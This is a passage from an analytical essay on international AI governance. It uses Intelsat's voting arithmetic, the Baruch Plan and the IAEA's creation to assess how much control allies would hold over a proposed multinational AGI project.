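Lipscy's book devotes a chapter to Intelsat. His theory implies that Intelsat could resist change while it was the only practical supplier, but would have to adapt once members and their customers had other options. Official accounts from the 1990s are consistent with this. Gleason, an official at the US government's telecommunications agency, testified in 1997 that private satellite firms and undersea cables threatened Intelsat and Inmarsat enough that they were considering restructuring. A Clinton White House paper lists Intelsat's remaining protections, including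 scarce orbital positions, tax advantages, immunity from competition law and, probably most important, limits on its rivals' access to national markets. Both accounts come from a government that favoured more competition, so they may overstate the effect of competition.

For AI, Lipscy's theory suggests that a standards forum would be easy to leave, because other governments could write different standards or start another forum with little difficulty. Political scientists call this competitive regime creation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) takes the term from Julia Morse and Robert Keohane and uses it to study the organisation whose founding agreement states signed in Shanghai in July 2026. MacAskill's project would be much harder to replace, because a rival would have to build its own frontier models. The project might therefore keep its rules for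 longer, but only while it kept its monopoly.

### Why rules might hold anyway

Ikenberry replies that the bargaining example leaves out what the partner loses by giving up established routines, investments and trusted partners. Suppose that loss is 15. The partner's alternative of 40 is then worth only 25, so it stays on the original terms of 30. Both views fit this calculation, but they differ over whether habits, past investments and trust usually matter enough to outweigh a better alternative. The views are close enough that Ikenberry, reviewing Lipscy's book in *Foreign Affairs*, called it "the most elegant and systematic explanation yet" of why rising powers take such different approaches to the existing order.

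Many famous cases fit both views. Ikenberry cites NATO's survival, but the Soviet collapse left the United States stronger relative to everyone else, so Krasner would also expect its institutions to last. The International Monetary Fund's old voting shares lasted a long time, but its members had no good substitute for the Fund. A better test is a body whose leader has lost much of its advantage and whose members could do about as well elsewhere. If the members keep the old terms for many years, habit and trust explain much of the body's durability. If the terms change soon after the alternatives improve, power explains more. The date of the change matters too, because Intelsat's founders promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and both views allow for a change that everyone agreed to in advance.

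The kind of rule also matters. Krasner found little conflict over the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s, when states mainly wanted to avoid interference. A rule that prevents a harm to everyone, such as a shared procedure for reporting AI accidents, might survive a change in the balance of power for the same reason. A limit on training is less likely to survive, because a country that has caught up may see the limit as a way to hold it back.

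Neither view deals well with a leader that changes its mind. According to *Theory before Policy* (2015), the American move towards competition in telecommunications in the 1980s made the United States a strong advocate of reorganising the world market, and the breakup of AT&T led companies and experts in other countries to question the old arrangements. Around the same time, as *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* describes, five companies applied to compete with Intelsat across the oceans, and the United States began to reconsider its commitment although no rival had overtaken it. If a leader can drop a rule this easily, it counts against Ikenberry more than a member's departure would, because the bargain is meant to bind the strongest state.

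## The case that rivals must help write the rules

A safety rule can fail because the leader drops it or because a capable rival never accepts it. When a state stayed out of Intelsat, the members lost some business and might face a competing network, but their own satellites kept working. A safety rule is more vulnerable, because a single state outside it can cause the harm that the members agreed to prevent. Some people conclude that a leader must draft the rules with its rivals, rather than settle them with its friends and invite the rivals later, because the rivals' refusal would do the most damage.

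### What one outsider can do

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that many researchers want international agreements on AI as well as national laws, because the harms would cross borders and competition between states could lead all of them to neglect safety.

Competition can do this even if the outsider never has an accident. If the members of a safety body test every new model for three months before using it, a rival that is two months behind them and does no testing will put its model into service a month before they do. If that happens a few times, the members' companies and armed forces will press for shorter tests.

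Not every state has to join. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and few countries have enough chips to reach the higher thresholds. But better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so over time more states will be able to build equally dangerous models. Some safety rules also work without rivals. Allies could report AI accidents to each other and learn from them whatever China did, but a limit on training would not last long if a capable state stayed outside it.

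### Drezner's four outcomes

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner set out when governments agree on common regulations. A firm that sells worldwide would rather make one version of its product, so it tends to follow the rules of its largest markets. The governments of those markets can then spread their rules abroad. Drezner called these governments great powers and counted two at the time, the United States and the European Union. Each would rather keep its existing rules, because changing them burdens its firms and voters, and sometimes that burden outweighs any benefit of a common rule. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he called agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance".

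In Drezner's model, smaller states cannot decide whether the rules will work, but they affect the form the rules take.

| | Smaller states side with the great powers, or with one of them | Smaller states resist, or scatter |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: managing the internet's system of addresses | Club standards: financial regulation after the crises of the 1990s |
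| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: genetically modified food | Sham standards: freedom of expression |

After the financial crises of the 1990s, both great powers wanted stricter regulation, while banks in developing countries faced heavy costs. The great powers avoided the large organisations and used small ones such as the Financial Stability Forum. They could not agree on genetically modified food, so each promoted its own rules and the rest of the world split between them. When the great powers disagree and other countries form no clear camps, governments sign principles that nobody can enforce. Drezner's example is Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which promises freedom of expression.

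A club in Drezner's sense still has the support of all the great powers. If China is a great power in AI, a forum of the United States and its allies would produce one of two rival standards, however many countries joined. In the same Cato Unbound exchange, Ann Florini objected that China and India would have to help make global rules. Drezner has since added China to his list of great powers.

AI currently shows signs of both rival standards and sham standards. ICAS's *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* contrasts an American approach, built on trusted networks and selective access, with a Chinese one that stresses wide participation, which China now pursues partly through WAICO. That looks like the beginning of rival standards. But Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that their priorities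 for AI were converging. This is only partly encouraging, because everyone may also be willing to sign sham standards.

Smaller states may matter more here than Drezner allowed. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that "technological swing states", middle powers with technical ability and freedom of manoeuvre, can mediate between the United States and China.

ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names and addresses, is the hardest case for Drezner's model. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007) accepts that the model works perhaps 75 to 80 percent of the time, but argues that ICANN was an American initiative that Europe accepted after minor concessions. When Europe later objected to American control, the model predicted that it would build an alternative. The EU did not, and the reviewer thinks no government would risk the economic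 benefits of a single internet. So a leader can sometimes write the rules largely by itself and keep an unhappy rival inside. The United States also had to limit its interference, because companies would have abandoned ICANN if Washington had overruled its decisions at will.

Leaving ICANN, like leaving Intelsat, meant losing a useful connection, but a limit on AI training does not offer one. A large market also gives a government less power over AI safety than over food or banking. The government can keep unsafe products out of its shops, but a rival can train a dangerous model for its own armed forces and never try to sell it. Atomic weapons raised the same difficulty.

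### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and several of its senior officials were considering giving them up. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's proposal to put half of an AI project's computing capacity outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

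President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because he was acceptable to Congress. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and left more of the mining and refining to private industry. The process would now begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with almost no loss.

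Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. His proposal kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. The two sides disagreed over whether Soviet disclosure or American disarmament should come first. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

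Both governments had serious fears. The United States was shrinking its army and counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. It also feared that talks might reveal how few bombs it had or help Soviet scientists build their own. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, so they were not worried enough about an arms race to give up much to avoid one.

Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack and that openness would weaken the regime. They also saw the United Nations as full of American allies. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

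Stalin may never have wanted an agreement. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses papers from Stalin's files to show that he approved a call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council in November 1946. Holloway cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. The first Soviet test came in August 1949.

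Zaidi and Dafoe give only limited support to the view that the Baruch Plan failed because the Americans wrote it alone. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and each stage of a gradual plan would have favoured one side. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power or far greater fear of an arms race. So a jointly written plan would probably have failed too, although Baruch's changes gave Moscow good reasons to refuse.

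Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson. A shocking new weapon and an unsettled world turned international control, an idea that would normally have sounded naive, into official American policy. But much of the support for it was shallow. Baruch's team wanted it only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and gave up on it when the Soviet Union refused. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that these lessons come from a single episode, whose course one large shock might have changed.

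### How Moscow came to join the IAEA

By the time President Eisenhower proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency, in a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, the Soviet Union had its own bomb and Stalin was dead. Eisenhower asked for much less than Baruch had. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international bank, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The first contributions would be small, and no government would have to accept worldwide inspection first.

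The two governments first negotiated alone. According to the U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, Moscow agreed in January 1954 to talk only if every second meeting dealt with a ban on nuclear weapons. In April it reasonably objected that the bank would take too little material to slow the arms race, and that power stations would produce more material for bombs. The Americans replied that the agency was not meant to control weapons, that governments could find ways to stop the diversion of material, and that they felt free to go ahead with other countries if the Soviet Union stayed out.

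The Soviet position then changed in steps. In September 1954 Moscow set out its terms for the agency for the first time. It said that no state or group should have a privileged position, that the agency should not harm any member's security, and that security questions should go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The next day Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the UN that the United States would keep working on the agency with other interested countries. By the end of November the Soviet government had stopped insisting on a pledge not to use nuclear weapons before it would cooperate on peaceful uses. In July 1955 it said it was ready to join negotiations on the agency, which was created two years later.

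*The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, also by Holloway, explains that Moscow expected to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world. Washington's readiness to proceed made that worry more pressing. In Gruber's terms, the United States had some go-it-alone power, and the Soviet Union preferred joining the agency to being left out of an American-run one. The agency also threatened Soviet security far less than Baruch's plan had, because it did not restrict Soviet weapons.

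The United States therefore started the IAEA alone but finished its terms with other countries. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes the drafting of the agency's statute as a remarkable act of cooperation between the two superpowers during a tense phase of the Cold War. The method worked because the agency had something to offer a rival. If a safety body only asked its members to hold back, a rival might be happy to be left out.

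### What AI writers take from the nuclear cases

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. Many writers propose an "IAEA for AI", and many others object. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also software, which inspectors cannot easily detect, and private companies do most of the development. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Governments also agree far less about the danger of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. According to Chatham House, lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis.

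Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal. It gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, provides cautionary examples of failed plans and makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Some of the works identify advanced chips as the part of AI that inspectors could check as they check uranium. In one of them, Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if governments prepare early. But chips give off no radiation, and someone who obtains a trained model's weights does not need the chips that trained it.

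Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will see any similar AI plan as unfair. MacAskill's project, in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, is open to that objection. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands.

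If that is right, rivals may write rules together most easily when neither expects to win. AI rivals may never reach that point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it can strike back after an attack, but that AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. Governments may therefore always hope to catch up or pull further ahead.

Campaigners and commentators draw different designs from the same history. Some of the treaties that Scholefield and colleagues review would let only one international laboratory train the most powerful AI systems, much as Oppenheimer's group proposed for dangerous atomic work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial measures aimed at particular dangers. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a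 group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the later US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate.

### The price of waiting for a rival

Sceptics reply that a rival inside the negotiations can delay an agreement or strip it of substance. The IAEA gives them some evidence. Eisenhower's main aim was to shrink both superpowers' stocks of nuclear material until neither had enough for a surprise knockout blow. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that when the agency started work in 1957, none of Eisenhower's four main tasks for it was likely to be achieved soon. TIME's *Lost Momentum* complained that governments wrangled for years before agreeing to set it up. Moscow also backed India and other developing countries when they opposed safeguards, the checks meant to stop states from turning civilian material into bombs.

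The Soviet Union was not the only cause. In 1954, well before the two sides agreed on anything, the United States told Moscow that the agency was not a plan for controlling weapons. Developing countries also objected to safeguards, which they feared would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", as the University of Vienna notes.

American officials feared the same kind of delay when they kept the satellite talks of 1962 to 1964 out of the United Nations. The atomic negotiations suggest that this fear was reasonable. After its note of April 1954, the Soviet government took more than four months to send another substantive reply. The agency came into being more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, while the satellite negotiations took two years.

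But leaving the Soviet Union out of the satellite talks did the United States little harm, since neither Soviet criticism nor Intersputnik stopped Intelsat's satellites from carrying calls. The quick satellite talks are therefore a better guide for rules that work when only allies follow them than for a limit that must also bind China.

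## How the voting rules divided control

The allies that negotiated with the United States between 1962 and 1964 got their treaty quickly. Their say under it depended on the voting rules, which anyone can test with arithmetic. The British government printed the agreements and their list of shares in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966).

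### The 1964 shares

Every member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the satellites' cost and ownership and its number of votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which ran Intelsat. The members expected to spend 200 million dollars, so each percentage point of voting power cost two million.

The negotiators set the quotas by expected telephone traffic. According to American papers collected in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, they relied mainly on forecasts for 1968, which a planning meeting in Rome produced in 1963 and traffic experts refined in Montreal in April 1964. The forecasts took little account of traffic other than telephone calls, or of regions that would first get modern communications through satellites. Forethought says the negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American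 share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Both choices favoured the United States, which already made the most long-distance calls.

Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0. The annex must be right, since its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. Forethought's figure also conflicts with its own minimum of 50.5 percent, because a share that started at 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9 as new members joined.

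The share could fall because countries not on the original list could together take up to 17 points, shrinking every existing quota in proportion. At that limit, each founder would keep 83 percent of its original quota.

| | Votes at the start | Votes once later members hold 17 points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe (fifteen signatories) | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
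| Later members | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, it decided ordinary questions, such as whether to approve a particular country's earth station, by a majority of the votes cast. The United States had that majority by itself.

Fourteen kinds of decision required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. They included the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, contracts above 500,000 dollars, launches, the terms for new members and Comsat's pay. The United States therefore needed 12.5 points from other members to pass a proposal, but it could block any of these proposals alone, because the others had only 39 points and would have needed 73.5.

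Western Europe could therefore block the United States on all fourteen, at least at first. Without European support, the Americans could get only the 8.5 points of Canada, Australia and Japan, four short of what they needed. But the Europeans had to stay together, because Britain had 8.4 points and France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the United States would have enough if any one of them voted with the Americans. Those three countries together could not block anything without help from smaller ones.

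On the most important early questions, even a united Europe could only delay a decision. If the committee had not chosen a type of satellite for global coverage within sixty days, the required margin over the largest member's vote fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The same rule applied to budgets, large contracts and launches for the first phases of the system. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points. A quorum required the same 8.5-point margin, so these three and the United States could have met and decided without any European members present. Europe had a more lasting veto over matters such as charges, accounts, the terms for new members and what Comsat earned as manager.

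### How new members weakened Europe's veto

The 17-point limit protected the American majority, which would have disappeared if later members had taken slightly more than 18 points. It did not protect Europe's veto in the same way. Once later members held 17 points, the United States could seek the 12.5 points it needed from other members outside Western Europe, which together held 24.1.

Europe would have lost the power to block decisions by itself well before that. When later members held about 4.4 points, Canada, Australia and Japan would still have had 8.1, giving the two groups a combined 12.5. Wider membership therefore weakened Europe's influence more than that of the United States, even though Europe kept its proportion of the founders' votes. The United States kept its majority and its veto, and gained more possible partners.

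This calculation assumes that the newcomers were not European, sided with the United States and could vote, but none of this was certain. For example, Yugoslavia became the 74th member in February 1970 with a quota of 0.10 percent, according to COMSAT (1970), the company's magazine.

Only members with a seat on the committee could vote. A seat required a quota of 1.5 percent, held either by one member or by a group that agreed to share a representative. Only nine founders qualified alone. The treaty let members keep their seats if their quotas shrank, but it did not help newcomers too small to qualify. From early 1966 the committee admitted small countries with quotas of 0.05 percent each, whatever their expected use, so thirty of them would have had to combine to fill one seat. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), written by two US State Department officials, describes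 this practice and mentions a group of thirteen Arab countries. By then Intelsat had 63 members and the committee had 18.

Points held by members without seats could not help the United States pass a proposal. If later members held all 17 points, the United States could do without Europe only if members with seats held at least about 5.4 of them. Otherwise Europe could still block a proposal, even if its own small countries had no seats, because a missing vote had the same effect as a vote against.

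The treaty also let members decline to pay if costs exceeded 200 million dollars. Other members could then take up their share, along with the votes. A poor country could therefore lose influence because the system expanded. The 50.6 percent figure was the lowest the American share could fall through new members joining, not a forecast.

### How the committee worked in practice

Forethought reports that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously, but gives no count of the split votes. The Americans may have given way on details until everyone was content, or members who could predict the result may have seen no point in forcing a vote. Either way, a member's influence probably depended a good deal on what happened before the meeting, when the manager prepared the proposals.

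As manager, Comsat drew up the yearly programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite and chose the contractors. It also cast the American votes, 61 percent of the total, on the committee that supervised this work. The committee set Comsat's policies and could reject its larger contracts, but the agreement named Comsat as manager and had no clause for replacing it. Members also had to pay their share of what Comsat had spent on the satellites before the treaty existed.

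Comsat was a private company, but the American government could use its votes, as well as its own knowledge of which countries had none. In a memorandum in the US National Archives, written before the 1969 conference, an official recommends that the government instruct Comsat to vote against a proposal on regional satellite systems. The same official wanted the State Department to ask smaller countries for their views first, particularly in Africa and Latin America, because some of them had no seat on the committee.

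By the late 1960s the other members wanted to reduce Comsat's control. Some proposed an international secretariat, and France suggested leaving the technical work to Comsat and giving policy and finance to a secretariat. Members also disagreed over whether Intelsat should have legal personality, meaning the ability to sign contracts and own property in its own name. It had none under the 1964 agreements, so Comsat signed for everyone. In a memorandum of February 1969, Comsat's lawyers argued that this arrangement worked well enough. They thought their foreign partners wanted the change partly to "reduce the dependence on and influence of Comsat", and they warned that it might bring the company a large tax bill. Although its own powers were in dispute, Comsat helped to prepare the American case through its representative on the legal committee that advised the American negotiators on this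 question.

The contract rules had a similar tension. Members had agreed to buy the best equipment at the best price. Work would go to member countries in rough proportion to their quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. Western Europe had to pay 61 million of the first 200 million dollars under its quotas, but a European firm had to match American firms that were years ahead before its country's quota counted. The Americans, with the largest quota, would also have won most of the contracts where bids were comparable.

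The Europeans got something for their money even when American firms won the contracts. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly from Intelsat work, and firms in any member country could use them without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites and not in a competing system. A European manufacturer could therefore learn from the programme and become a better supplier to Intelsat.

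### What the United States expected to lose

The 1964 agreement required the committee to report by the start of 1969 on what should replace the agreement, and the report had to represent all shades of opinion. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The founders hoped to have new arrangements in force by January 1970, but the old ones would continue until the new ones took effect, so delay suited the Americans.

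Their opening proposal, in October 1967, would have kept much of that power. Votes would follow actual use of the satellites instead of old forecasts, no member could cast more than half of them, and every substantive decision would need two-thirds. The United States expected to hold more than a third of the votes for at least the next few years, so it would keep its veto. Comsat would stay on as manager. The members could replace it only if the governing body proposed a change and an assembly of all members approved it, each by two-thirds of the weighted votes, so the United States could in effect have vetoed Comsat's dismissal at either step.

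A year later American officials no longer believed they could get this. Doyle and Miller judged that permanent arrangements with a US veto were "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. In October 1968 the European governments that coordinated their satellite policy had demanded that weighted voting not allow any one country, or any two or three of the largest investors together, to impose or block a decision. Some American officials also thought a veto would alienate Latin America and discourage Soviet bloc countries from joining. Others replied that the veto followed naturally from American leadership and that the United States should not give it up for nothing.

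Doyle and Miller thought the United States could give up its veto by accepting either fewer votes or a rule that one or two members could not block a decision by themselves. They much preferred the rule, since it would leave the United States with all the votes it needed to pass decisions. They also thought the United States would lose little, because it could almost certainly find two or more other members unwilling to overrule it on anything important. In return for the veto, they suggested asking for something of similar value, such as a promise that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years.

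They were relaxed about an assembly of all the members. One French suggestion, as they summarized it, was a yearly meeting to "sprinkle holy water on future plans". They advised giving the assembly whatever would "enhance its prestige and sense of reality" without moving the basic decisions out of the governing body. An assembly without much power, they wrote, would have to give each country one vote. If it gained real power, the United States might insist on weighted votes there too.

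### The conference of 1969 to 1971

In the talks themselves, each country had one vote. A small group had reached agreement by consensus in 1964, but a paper filed with *INTELSAT Conference Issues* doubted that this could work among 63 countries. The paper predicted that partners would resent any American proposal for weighted voting at the conference and cite it as proof that the United States wanted to dominate Intelsat. It proposed a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, with one vote for each member government.

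Poorer countries that had no part in the 1964 negotiations were now helping to organise the work. According to *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), the committee on structure and voting had a working group of seven: Algeria, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

By Forethought's account, agreement took more than two years. The first session ran from 24 February to 21 March 1969 and ended by setting up a committee to narrow down the proposals. The committee met three times that year. At the second session, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The last session opened on 14 April 1971, and the delegates agreed on a text in May.

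The 1971 treaty (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981) divided the work among bodies with different voting rules.

| Body | Members | Votes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each; two-thirds for substance | Treaty amendments, long-term policy, views on separate satellite systems |
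| Meeting of Signatories | The telecommunications agencies and companies that invested | One each; two-thirds for substance | General rules on earth stations, charges and the allocation of capacity |
| Board of Governors | About twenty representatives of the larger investors, plus up to five for regional groups of small ones | By use of the satellites, up to 40 percent | Satellites, budgets, contracts and charges |

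Forethought's summary gives the Meeting of Signatories weighted votes, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote. The difference matters a little, because it gave a small country an equal vote on the general rules as well as on broad policy in the Assembly. But the Meeting could make those rules only on the Board's recommendation, and many of the Assembly's powers were only to express its views. The Board made the important daily decisions, as the Americans had wanted. According to a document published by the US State Department, governments disagreed about whether a proposed separate system that failed to win two-thirds support in the Assembly had been rejected.

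Each member's investment now followed its actual use of the satellites. Its votes on the Board did too, except for use by certain specialised and domestic services. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The treaty divided any excess equally among the other governors, which gave the smallest the largest proportional gain. If the United States had 50 percent and the Board had twenty governors, each of the other nineteen would gain about half a percentage point, so a governor with 1 percent would end up with slightly more than 1.5 percent.

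A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held.

On a Board of twenty governors where the United States holds the full 40 percent of the vote, it needs at least three other governors, with at least 26.7 points between them, to pass a measure. It also needs at least three others to block one. With 40 points, the United States can keep everyone else from reaching two-thirds of the vote, but seventeen governors can pass a measure without two-thirds, so it loses if only two governors join it in opposition.

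That is what the Europeans had demanded in October 1968. Three governors could not impose a decision, because the first route required four, and they could not block one, because the second route allowed for three opponents. The Americans ended up making both concessions that Doyle and Miller had set out as alternatives, fewer votes and no veto. As the largest user of the system, however, the United States would seldom have trouble finding three partners.

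The treaty also limited the American veto over amendments. Once the Assembly had approved an amendment, it could take effect if two-thirds of the member states accepted it and together held two-thirds of the investment. It could also take effect if 85 percent of the states accepted it, whatever their investment. In an organisation of eighty states, 68 could have changed the treaty against the wishes of the United States and eleven others.

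Comsat lost its position more slowly. It got a contract to continue technical and operational management for six years after the treaty took effect, until February 1979. At first, an international secretary general handled the remaining administration. He could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A director general with authority over Comsat was to take charge by the end of 1976. The six-year contract resembles what Doyle and Miller had suggested asking for in exchange for the veto, whether or not anyone described it as an exchange. Intelsat also gained legal personality, which Comsat's lawyers had resisted.

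The members dropped a rule that had favoured the United States by dividing contracts according to quota when bids were comparable. Intelsat would now hold open international tenders and award contracts for the best combination of quality, price and delivery. If several bids qualified, it would choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. The new rules guaranteed European firms no particular share.

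The United States could still have blocked the new treaty and kept the 1964 rules indefinitely, because the treaty could not take effect without states holding two-thirds of the old quotas, and the Americans alone held more than half. But any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, and the Americans needed foreign earth stations as much as ever. Their readiness to sign is decent evidence that a leader will sometimes give up formal control while it is still ahead, but weaker evidence that it would do so without having promised to at the start, or in a field where it needed its partners less.

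### The same arithmetic for an AGI project

The AGI project that MacAskill proposed through Forethought would also weight votes by investment. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, the eight other founders together would get 15 percent, and countries in good standing would get 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes.

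Suppose first that buyers have taken all the shares, every point carries a vote, and the eight founders have just under two points each. The United States then has 52 percent of the vote, so it can make ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. For a major decision it needs another 14.7 points, close to the 12.5 it needed in Intelsat.

The allies, however, have a much smaller share of the non-American points here than they had in 1964. Western Europe then held 30.5 of 39, whereas the other eight founders here hold 15 of 48. The United States could get the 14.7 more points it needs for a major decision from the remaining 33, even if all eight opposed it.

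MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves this out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a mistake, but the founders' protection depends entirely on that clause.

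It matters even more if private investors buy shares, because those shares would carry no votes. If they bought all 23 points on sale, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be 67.5 percent of them, giving the United States two-thirds by itself. It would reach two-thirds once private investors held 22 points. If the 10 points for countries in good standing also carried no votes, which the proposal leaves unclear, 12 points in private hands would be enough.

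| Assumption | US share of the votes | Major decisions under the main proposal | Major decisions under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point votes | 52.0% | US needs five other founders and 14.7 more points | US needs 14.7 more points, from anyone |
| Private investors hold 23 points | 67.5% | US needs five other founders | US decides alone |
| Private investors hold 23 points, and the 10 points for countries in good standing do not vote | 77.6% | US needs five other founders | US decides alone |

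The same thing could happen without private investors. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, and unsold shares presumably would not vote, so the United States might have two-thirds of the votes from the first day. Under the draft treaty it could then choose which company builds the AI, decide when to deploy a model and change the treaty itself, without any ally's consent. MacAskill cannot intend this, since he wants real limits on American power.

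The effect would reverse if the treaty required two-thirds of all the equity instead of two-thirds of the votes, because private shares would then work like permanent abstentions. If private investors held 23 points, only 25 voting points would remain outside the United States, 15 of them belonging to the other founders. The United States would need 14.7 of those 25 points, so it could no longer pass a major decision without some of the other founders. Another remedy would be to fix the American share at 52 percent of the votes, regardless of its share of the equity. MacAskill's summary says that the United States gets 52 percent of votes, but his more detailed rules would not guarantee it.

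Board seats could cause trouble, as they did in Intelsat. Only countries with more than one percent of the investment would sit on the project's board. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9 of the 10 points for countries in good standing. Unless it bought more, it would have no seat, and neither would any other country that relied on its free allocation. A founder with a small part of the 15 points could also go without a seat. If only board members' votes counted, the American share would rise again.

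The list of major decisions matters as much as the votes needed for them. MacAskill's list includes the values that developers build into the AI, the release of model weights, the exclusion of would-be members and the enforcement of the rules. It omits approving a large training run outside the project and changing the amount of computation above which a run needs approval. He does not present the list as complete, but if these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone, and could permit an American company to train a model that the project was meant to prevent.

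Enforcement would be a major decision, and no group of countries could reach the required two-thirds without the United States. The other members could therefore never pass a vote to punish an American breach, and would have to rely on their shutdown switches and their parts of the encryption key.

In all these cases the allies can block decisions but cannot force them. If the founders' clause survives, four of them can stop the project from deploying a model they think unsafe. They cannot make it run another test or pause training if the United States wants to continue. Intelsat's members were in the same position in 1964, but there a refusal usually just delayed a satellite or a contract. For a safety body, the power to block is enough only when doing nothing is safe.

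The 1971 formula would give the allies more power. With a 40 percent limit on any member's vote and a rule that all governors but three could carry a decision, a Board could order a pause over American objections. But the United States would lose the majority that MacAskill thinks it would need before it agreed to join.

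## How the Soviet Union responded

The Soviet Union turned down an invitation to join Intelsat in 1964 and took no part in the bargaining over its votes. *Intersputnik* (1972), a secret US Central Intelligence Agency memorandum that has since been declassified, reviewed the Soviet reasons. It reported that the Soviet Union would have held 0.5 percent of the votes if it had joined at the start, against 61 percent for the United States.

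Half a point would have given the Soviet Union almost no power under the 1964 rules. A seat on the committee that ran Intelsat required 1.5 points, so the Soviet Union would have had to share a representative with other small members, even though it had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. Canada, Australia and Japan together had seventeen times as many votes as it would have had.

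### The Soviet objections

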